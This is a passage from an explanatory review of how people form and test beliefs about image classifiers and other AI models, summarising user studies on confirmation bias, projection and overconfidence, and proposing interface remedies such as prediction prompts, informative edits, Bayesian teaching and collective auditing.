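Classifiers may make the trap less dangerous because they output another class instead of just "no". Klayman and Ha describe Tweney and colleagues' (1980) version of the number puzzle, in which the experimenter labeled sets "DAX" if they fit the rule and "MED" if they didn't. People solved it much more often, although they used even fewer negative tests. They treated DAX and MED as two rules and looked for examples of both. Similarly, someone who asks what makes the classifier output "husky" might try different kinds of ground and discover that the ground has to be dark. This is unlikely to help as much with 1,000 classes, since "everything except coffee mugs" follows no simple rule.

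Editing tools can encourage users to try edits that they expect to confirm their beliefs. In Yun's tool, users paint over what they think is irrelevant. Someone who believes that the classifier needs the whole mug will paint over the table, get "coffee mug" again, and take this as confirmation. But they'd get the same result if the handle alone were enough. The physician who stretched a heartbeat to push a network towards "normal" also tried only the edit that was supposed to work.

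This evidence comes from number puzzles and similar tasks, so it doesn't show how common the problem is among people who explore image classifiers. Klayman and Ha note that people test more widely when they have plenty of attempts and no pressure to decide quickly, and a fast editing tool might provide both. A researcher can spot the problem by asking users to predict the classifier's output before each edit. A user who predicts "wolf" every time, is always right and grows more confident probably hasn't tried anything that could prove them wrong.

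### Expecting the classifier to see as people do

When people don't know how a classifier works, they can fall back on how they see the image themselves. Yang and colleagues' participants did this to some extent, since they mostly expected the classifier to choose the true label. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, report that people in their earlier work also attributed aspects of their own perception to an image classifier, and didn't learn to predict its answers over several trials.

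In their newer study, 149 participants worked with a classifier that labelled photos as baseball or not baseball. Many of the non-baseball photos showed other sports. For each of 60 photos, participants gave their own label, predicted the classifier's label, and then saw the label the classifier had given. In the second and third blocks of 20 photos, one group also saw each photo's four nearest neighbours, the photos most similar to it according to the classifier's internal features.

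| Block | Correct predictions (of 20), photo only | Correct predictions (of 20), with neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.0 | 12.3 (no neighbours yet) |
| 2 | 13.4 | 13.9 |
| 3 | 12.8 | 14.3 |

The classifier was right on 14 photos in every block, so someone who assumed it never made mistakes would have scored 14. The average score of the group without neighbours never reached 14, even after 40 photos with feedback. Its members must have predicted mistakes on photos the classifier got right, perhaps ones that looked difficult to a person. Neighbours helped when they belonged to the class the classifier chose, but tended to mislead people when they didn't.

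In written comments, one participant reasoned that a soccer ball was much larger than any ball in a typical baseball picture, which is a good reason for a person but not necessarily for the classifier. Another, who predicted well, started with bats and gloves and later decided that the field and uniforms mattered more.

Exploring a classifier can also affect how users themselves label photos. Participants' own labels were about 98% correct when they saw only the photo. In the group shown neighbours, accuracy fell from 98.9% in the first block to 92.4% and 93.4% in the next two. For one photo, it was only 56%, compared with 99% in the other group. Glasgow and colleagues suggest that people may "mechanomorphize" themselves, or start to see pictures as the classifier does.

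Exploration may have shifted people's own labels towards the classifier's answers, but the researchers compared those labels with the true class, not with the classifier's answers. People may instead have trusted the neighbours, many of which the researchers had chosen from the other class. Either way, a study that uses people's own labels as a baseline should collect them before the exploration starts. If the labels drift towards the classifier's answers, people's predictions based on their own perception will improve even though they have learned nothing about the features the classifier uses.

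These participants couldn't edit the photos, and Glasgow and colleagues point out that they had no way to test many ideas about what the classifier used. Editing could correct mistaken ideas. In Cabrera and colleagues' demonstration, a different classifier still recognised a baseball player after the ball, glove and base were removed, which would surprise a user who thought it depended on them. But a user who expects the classifier to rely on equipment may never think to edit the field.

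Projection is easiest to detect when a study asks users both to label each image themselves and to predict the classifier's label. If a user's two answers nearly always match, even after the user has seen the classifier make mistakes, the user is probably relying on their own perception. Such users will also tend to explain their predictions by describing what is in the image, with little reference to how the classifier labeled earlier images.

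### Building a rule on one striking case

The loan study, *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021), shows in more detail how people draw conclusions while they explore. Participants saw a table of 16 loan applications with an AI's estimate of the risk that each borrower would miss a payment. Colours showed how much each detail raised or lowered the estimate. Participants could load 16 other applications, or enter a made-up one and change its details to see the new estimate.

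Six participants thought aloud while they did this. Most of them looked for a case with an unusually strong colour, copied it into the editable row, and changed one detail at a time. This is a reasonable way to start, and it led one participant to realise that some details influenced each other's effects. But they then had to decide whether the odd case was an exception or an example of a rule, which some said was difficult.

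When an effect contradicted what participants already believed, they looked for something memorable to rely on. One participant concluded that self-employed people in rural areas were high-risk, and missed that another detail, such as gender, also mattered. Some assumed that an effect would continue in the same direction, so if two dependants lowered the risk, three would lower it further. When they found cases that didn't fit, they called the AI illogical.

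The study had only six participants, so it can't show how common these mistakes are, but it does show that editing doesn't prevent them. Photographs may make them worse, because a vivid picture is easier to remember than a row in a table. In Kirchler and colleagues' demonstration, make-up moved the classifier's prediction towards "smiling" for one face and away from it for another. A user who started with the first face could easily infer a rule about make-up that the second contradicts.

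Users who have mistaken a single memorable case for a general rule tend to describe one picture when asked about the rule. It helps to ask for a second picture in which the same thing happened and one in which it shouldn't, because users with a general rule can provide both and these users often can't.

### Reading more into a result than it shows

A user may understand a result correctly and then infer something it doesn't contain. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested this with 200 people and a model that predicted health risks from seven measurements, such as age and glucose level. Each participant saw four types of explanation and judged two statements about each as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation contained the answer to only one of the statements, so the correct response to the other was "impossible to infer".

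The study used fixed explanations, but two of them closely resemble what someone sees when exploring a model interactively. One was a chart of how the prediction changed when two measurements varied and the other five stayed the same, much as if someone had moved two sliders through every position. People understood the chart well, with 85% correct on the statement it addressed. But many accepted the claim that these two measurements were the most influential of the seven, although the chart showed nothing about the other five.

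The other was a counterfactual explanation, which gave the smallest change that would lead to a different prediction. With this explanation, 53% judged the answerable statement correctly. Only 39% recognised that it didn't show how important the changed measurements were, the best result of the four types. Guessing among the three options would have given 33%. Some people may have avoided "impossible to infer" because they assumed that a quiz question must have an answer, so the figures may overstate how much people would infer on their own.

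A user who varies only the snow and the fur colour may mistakenly call them the two most important features without having tested any others. Another user may make the same mistake by removing a mug's handle, seeing the label change, and deciding that the handle matters most. The edit shows that the handle made a difference in that photo, but not that other features matter less or that the handle matters in other photos.

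People can also infer that a system has an ability merely because its explanation mentions it. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) used systems that answer questions about pictures and explain their answers in words. For half of the test items, the systems received the picture in greyscale while participants saw it in colour. The researchers chose items that the systems answered correctly in colour and incorrectly in greyscale. They hoped the explanations would help participants notice that the system couldn't detect colour.

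Eighty participants saw only the systems' answers, and another 80 also saw the reasons. Participants rated the greyscale systems' ability to recognise colours on a scale from 1 to 5. Average ratings ranged from 1.7 to 1.8 without reasons and from 1.9 to 2.4 with them, depending on the system and the type of picture. Participants who saw reasons also gave higher ratings for shapes, materials, the general scene and overall competence.

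The reasons often contained plausible colours that the system must have guessed. One system classified a picture as autumn "because the trees are green and the grass is dry", though it had received no colour information. A reader who can see green trees will naturally take this as a sign that the system detected their colour.

The effect was modest, since even the higher ratings were near the bottom of the scale, and people still rated colour slightly below the other abilities. Participants also saw a mix of colour and greyscale items from several systems, so they had little chance to form an impression of any one system. The study is therefore better evidence of how people judge single answers than of their lasting mental models. Participants couldn't explore the systems either, so they couldn't discover that recolouring the trees without changing their brightness would leave the answer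 the same.

In both studies, users believe more than their evidence supports. An observer can ask the user which edit or picture supports a claim. "The handle matters most" needs a comparison with other features, and "it recognises colours" needs a case in which changing the colour changed the classifier's answer. A user who can point only to one successful edit or a well-written sentence has inferred the rest of the claim.

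### Feeling sure too early

All of these mistakes are harder to correct when people feel they already understand. Psychologists call one form of this the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they know how a bicycle or a tide works until they have to explain it. One reason is that people who can name the visible parts of a thing feel they understand how it works. Knowing that a classifier reacts to snow, fur and ears could create the same feeling.

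Chromik and colleagues looked for this illusion among 40 people who took part in the loan study with a moderator and 107 who did it alone online. Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several points. A rating of 4 meant they thought they knew the relative importance of the details, and a 7 meant they thought they also knew the exact effects and how the details influenced each other.

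| When people gave the rating | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing only the AI's estimates | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring with explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the AI worked | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After a test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The test had eight questions, six about the AI's estimate for a new application and two about which of three applications had the highest or lowest risk. People averaged 2.85 correct answers with a moderator and 2.66 online, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. They had learned something, but much less than their ratings implied.

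The large drop at the end is weak evidence for the illusion, because almost anyone would lower their rating after seeing such a result. The drop after writing an explanation is more convincing, because nobody had told participants they were wrong. This earlier drop was clear only with a moderator, where 48% lowered their rating, compared with 25% online. The study also had no group that saw the explanations but couldn't edit an application, so it can't show whether exploring made people more overconfident than reading would have.

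People can also be more confident when they are wrong. In the health study, Xuan and colleagues found that people who correctly judged what an explanation contained were more confident than those who didn't. But when the explanation didn't give enough information to judge a statement, people who wrongly chose "true" or "false" were more confident than those who saw that they couldn't tell. This reversal was statistically significant for two of the four types of explanation. More information doesn't always raise confidence, however. The baseball group with neighbours predicted the classifier's answers better than the other group, but was slightly less confident (4.75 against 4.89 out of 7).

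A high rating that falls when the user has to write down the rule is a good sign of false confidence, but a rating that stays high doesn't rule it out. The online participants' ratings hardly changed until they saw how many questions they had got wrong. They spent an average of 6.7 minutes on their explanations, compared with 10.9 minutes for participants with a moderator.

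## Helping users test their beliefs better

With most editing tools, users have to decide on their own what to try and what the result means. Designers can help with both, starting with a question that users can answer in a few seconds.

### Predicting before looking

Before each edit, the tool can ask users to predict the label and the approximate confidence score, and to say how sure they are. A written prediction makes it harder for them to decide afterwards that they had expected a surprising result. Predicting the score should also help people who treat every small change as evidence. Someone who expected a score to fall from 0.90 to 0.30 can't easily count a fall to 0.88 as support.

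Asking users how sure they are may be useful in itself. *I-CEE* (Rong, Qian and colleagues, 2023) describes the hypercorrection effect, a finding from education research that people learn more from an error the more confident they were in it.

Users clearly need to do more than predict an image classifier's labels. In the baseball study, participants predicted the classifier's label for every photo before seeing the label, yet those who weren't shown similar photos hardly improved. Because everyone made predictions, the study can't show whether people would have learned even less without them. But a prediction only helps if the result can prove it wrong, and participants couldn't choose which photos they saw.

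### Choosing an edit that separates two beliefs

People tend to test cases that fit their belief, so a tool could suggest edits whose results should differ depending on which belief is right. Suppose a user is unsure whether the husky classifier answers "wolf" when there is snow on the ground or when the ground is pale, and considers the two rules equally likely. The classifier correctly labels a photo of a husky on dark grass, and the user can replace the grass with sunlit snow, snow in deep shade, or pale sand. The table gives made-up probabilities that the answer will change to "wolf".

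| New ground | If the rule is snow | If the rule is pale ground | Expected information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlit snow | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Shaded snow | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Pale sand | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.53 |

One bit is enough to decide between two equally likely rules with certainty. To calculate the last column, let *H*(*p*) be the uncertainty about a result that has probability *p*:

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*).

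The expected information is the user's uncertainty about the result minus the average uncertainty that would remain if they knew the rule. For the sand, the overall probability of "wolf" is 0.5, so the expected information is *H*(0.5) − ½ (*H*(0.1) + *H*(0.9)) = 1 − 0.47 = 0.53.

A user who believes the classifier relies on snow would naturally try an edit with sunlit snow, but that edit can't distinguish a reliance on snow from a reliance on pale ground. If the classifier answers "wolf" when the ground is sand, the user's confidence that it relies on pale ground should rise from 0.5 to 0.9, and a second such result on a different photo should raise it to 0.99.

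The users who most need the sand edit may expect to learn little from it. For someone already 95% sure that the classifier relies on snow, the edit's expected information falls to 0.12 bits. A tool should therefore rank edits as if the rival rules were equally likely, even when the user favors one.

The tool also needs a second rule to compare with the first. It could prompt users for two explanations of each surprising result, or take candidate rules from the reference importance. This would help people like the medical students who didn't use the heart-trace editor because they couldn't think of anything to test. The nearest evidence that such hints work comes from Arora and colleagues' hotel-review study, where a list of influential words made explorers much better at flipping the classifier's answer, although the list wasn't designed to separate rival beliefs.

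### Choosing examples for the user

A program can also choose the pictures users see. In Bayesian teaching, it uses a model of how a learner reasons to select examples that should move the learner towards the right belief. This method treats explanation as a kind of teaching, which Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths describe as a process where a person who knows a concept chooses the examples. For image classifiers, the method aims to correct people's assumption that a classifier will label pictures as they would.

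Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian teaching*, tried this with a classifier based on ResNet-50. For each target photo, their program picked four training photos, two from the class the classifier had chosen and two from an alternative. A simulated learner, built on the same network, then judged how well the target fitted each pair. If *m* is its fit with the classifier's class and *a* its fit with the alternative, then

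helpfulness = *m* / (*m* + *a*).

If a target fits two flagpole photos five times as well as two barn photos, its score for "flagpole" is 5/6, or about 0.83. The program searched about a million combinations and kept examples that scored above 0.8.

The analysis covers 631 people recruited online. Each person predicted which of two classes the classifier chose for each of 150 photos, without feedback. The classifier had misclassified 100 of the photos. The 15 groups differed in whether they saw class names, examples and heatmaps. In the main comparison, 76 people saw only the target photo and the class names, while 66 also saw helpful examples and heatmaps.

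| Correct predictions | No explanation | Helpful examples and heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| All photos | 49.8% | 55.0% |
| Classifier wrong | 32.5% | 44.0% |
| Classifier right | 85.3% | 78.9% |

People became better at predicting the classifier's errors and worse at predicting its correct answers, so the overall gain of 5 points depends on the unusual mix of photos. The same percentages would give a gain of about 2.5 points on a balanced set, and a loss of almost 5 points for a classifier that is right 90% of the time. Even with this help, people expected the classifier to give the true label on more than half of the photos it got wrong.

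The chosen examples also contributed less than the heatmaps. Across all the groups, heatmaps improved predictions when the classifier was wrong, whereas examples made no significant difference overall. Predictions were better with helpful examples than with "random" ones, but only when the classifier was right. Even that comparison favored the helpful examples, because the researchers had spread the helpfulness of the "random" ones evenly from 0 to 1, so some pointed to the wrong answer.

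The examples may also have revealed the classifier's answer, because the program chose them to lead people to that answer and they stayed on the screen while people made their predictions.

How well Bayesian teaching works depends on how accurately it models the learner. For their 2022 theory, Yang and colleagues replaced the simulated network with a model of how people read heatmaps. The model starts with what people predict without a heatmap, then shifts that prediction towards each label according to how closely the heatmap matches the regions other people had outlined as important for that label. Across the pictures, the model's predictions correlated at 0.86 with participants' average answers. A designer could use such a model to find misleading heatmaps before anyone sees them.

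*I-CEE* chooses different examples for each person. Users first label some pictures, and the program estimates which visual concepts they rely on. Someone who sorts objects by colour, for example, may treat a red cylinder and a red cube as the same class. The program then favours pictures on which it predicts the user and the classifier will disagree. In a study with 100 people, this improved predictions of the classifier's answers significantly more than Bayesian teaching did. One weakness is that Rong and colleagues infer people's misunderstandings of the classifier from their own labels. That should work for a user who projects their own perception onto the classifier, but not for one who already knows that it classifies pictures differently.

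### Showing what doesn't matter

Examples and counterfactuals mostly draw attention to features that matter, so a user can learn that snow is relevant and still wrongly believe that the husky's colour is too. Alterfactual images are meant to correct such beliefs. They change the original picture as much as possible while keeping the classifier's answer the same. An alterfactual must also stay as far as the original from the decision boundary, the point at which the answer would change. This rules out images that keep the same answer but move close to another class.

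Mertes, Huber and colleagues (2024), in *Relevant Irrelevance*, generated such images for a network that distinguishes ankle boots from sneakers in small greyscale images. They trained an image generator to produce realistic shoes that looked very different from the original but kept the classifier's answer and the estimated distance to the decision boundary. The generated images changed features such as the shoe's shade or the width of the boot's shaft, and 96% kept the original label. They also generated counterfactuals, which switched the label with as little change as possible, for instance by removing the shaft.

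The study divided 131 people into four groups. One group saw alterfactuals, one saw counterfactuals, one saw both and one saw neither. Each person predicted the classifier's answers for eight pictures, two for each combination of true and predicted class, and saw the correct answer after each prediction. Participants then rated how relevant four features were.

- For the **relevant features**, the presence of a shaft and of a raised heel, the groups' ratings didn't differ significantly. People without explanations already did very well on these.
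- For the **irrelevant features**, the width of the shaft and the shoe's colour and pattern, there was no significant difference either, although these were the features that alterfactuals should have helped with.

People who saw alterfactuals were significantly better at predicting the classifier's answers than people who saw counterfactuals or no explanation. Adding counterfactuals to the alterfactuals gave no significant further benefit.

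Mertes and colleagues suggest that people already had a good idea of what distinguishes boots from sneakers, which left little room for improvement in the ratings. This is plausible, but the alterfactuals may also have improved people's predictions by revealing the classifier's choice. The researchers trained the generator to make each alterfactual resemble the class the classifier had chosen. When the classifier mistook a boot for a sneaker, the alterfactual probably looked more like a sneaker, and people could see it while they made their prediction.

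The reference answers were also uncertain, because the researchers chose the relevant and irrelevant features using their experience and two explanation methods, one of them LIME. An earlier study by the same group found the reverse pattern, with alterfactuals improving people's judgements of which features mattered but not their predictions. That study used numerical features and a made-up classifier with a fixed rule, so the researchers knew the right answers.

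Someone exploring a classifier can make a rough alterfactual by hand by changing the husky's colour, pose and breed together while leaving the ground alone. If the score hardly changes, they have reason to doubt that any of the three features matters to the classifier. But this can mislead them when one feature can replace another. In the mug example, an alterfactual could remove the handle without changing the answer or the logit, because the coffee can take the handle's place.

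### Stating what a result leaves open

Users also draw conclusions that a result doesn't support, such as taking a successful edit as proof that the edited feature matters most. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing each explanation with a second one that supplies what people are likely to infer wrongly from the first. In the paper's example, an AI predicts someone's risk of a heart attack, and a chart shows that cholesterol contributes most. The person may think that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough. A counterfactual corrects this by showing that lower blood pressure and more exercise would also change the prediction.

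The second explanation should add something new and repeat little of the first, but share enough context with it that people can connect the two. It may be broader or more detailed. For images, a heatmap and an edit of the region it marks would make a good pair, since recolouring the region can show whether its colour matters. Xuan and colleagues tested no users in this paper, but they argue that free exploration doesn't guarantee that people learn what they need to know.

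Adding explanations doesn't guarantee that users will test their beliefs better. Before building its chatbot, the *Explanation Navigator* team interviewed nine people about an AI that scored credit applications. When the interviewees saw three kinds of explanation side by side, they tended to pick a favourite and use the others to confirm what they already thought. One person used a chart to decide which factors mattered most, although it couldn't show this, and then treated another chart's apparent agreement as proof.

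When someone asks a question that the current explanation can't answer, the chatbot first corrects the mistake by explaining why it can't, then shows an explanation that can. In the main study, 316 people saw one of two kinds of explanation for credit applicants' scores. One was a chart of how much each factor contributed to the score. The other showed how the score would change if one factor varied and the rest stayed the same, much like moving one slider in an editing tool. Some people got only a short note with the explanation, some used a limited chatbot that pointed out what the explanation couldn't show, and the rest used the full chatbot.

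Everyone then answered ten questions about new applicants, this time without using the chatbot. The explanation didn't contain enough information to answer six of them, so the correct response to those was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table shows how often people recognised this.

| Explanation | Short note | Limits pointed out | Full chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution of each factor | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
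| Effect of varying one factor | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

The full chatbot also raised accuracy on the answerable questions by about 13 points for both kinds of explanation. That accuracy would have fallen if people had simply chosen "cannot tell" more often after hearing many times that an explanation couldn't answer their question. Extra time may account for some of the gain over the short note, since both chatbot groups took over five minutes longer. It can't easily explain the full chatbot's lead over the limited one, because those two groups took about equally long.

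The study measured whether people understood the explanations, not whether their beliefs about the AI were correct, and it used tables instead of pictures. An image editor could still use the method. When removing a mug's handle changes the label, the editor could display a message that the handle mattered in this photo but that it's still unknown whether the coffee matters more, and then offer to remove the coffee.

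Some warnings need to address users' beliefs about the world as well as about the AI. In two experiments with salary predictions, *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions* found that counterfactual explanations increased people's belief that the factors they mentioned cause higher or lower salaries. The results suggest that a corrective message might prevent this.

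### Pooling many users' tests

None of these remedies helps much if the true rule hasn't occurred to anyone. Involving more people can help, because they will notice different things. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021), in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, studied cases in which ordinary users investigated a system together. The best-known case involved Twitter's image-cropping program, which predicted where people would look rather than assigning classes.

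In September 2020, a user posted a picture of himself beside a colleague with darker skin, and the preview showed only the lighter-skinned man. He flipped the picture and got the same result. Other users then posted a tall picture with Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was at. Somebody suggested that the color of the ties might be the reason, since McConnell's was red and Obama's was blue. A user swapped the ties, but the preview still showed McConnell.

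The tie swap was an informative edit because the two beliefs predicted different previews. The result was strong evidence against the belief about the tie, but the two photos still differed in other ways, and users went on to test backgrounds, contrast, cartoon characters and dogs. Twitter said it had tested the program for bias before using it, but users found a pattern that Twitter had missed.

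More participants don't necessarily mean a more accurate conclusion. Business owners on the review site Yelp suspected that it hid good reviews of businesses that refused to buy advertising. They discussed this for years but never proved it. Users of Booking.com had no way to talk to each other on the site, yet correctly worked out that its hotel ratings couldn't fall below 2.5 out of 10.

Selective sharing is a particular danger. Suppose a cropping program picks one of two people at random, and 1,000 users each test a pair in both orders. About 250 of them will see the lighter-skinned person chosen both times. If only those users post their results, an unbiased program will look very biased. A shared log should therefore include every test, along with the prediction the user made beforehand. Shen and colleagues found that participants in all four of the cases they examined closely lacked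 a good way to keep track of each other's findings. They suggest that some participants summarise the findings for the others.

### What guidance can cost

A guide that picks the tests also limits what users can find. A tool that includes only the rules "animal" and "snow" will never suggest testing pale sand. Bayesian teaching has a similar limit, since its examples steer people towards an answer that the program already has. Shen and colleagues raise a similar concern about experts. A Twitter engineer told users that the cropping program didn't use facial recognition, which could save them from pursuing a wrong idea, but too much expert involvement might discourage people from pursuing their own ideas.

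Guidance can also reduce the benefit of choosing one's own tests, since a suggested edit may answer a question the user hasn't asked yet.

Good suggestions needn't take up many of a user's edits. In the example with the husky on dark grass, two sand edits with the same result were enough to make one rule 99% likely. If a user has time for ten edits, the tool could suggest two or three and leave the rest to them. Letting users explore freely first would be better still, so that their ideas are recorded before the tool's suggestions can influence them.

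Researchers who test a tool that suggests image edits should check users' beliefs about features the tool never suggested editing. Otherwise the tool could score well by teaching users about the features on the questionnaire, even if they had stopped looking for others.
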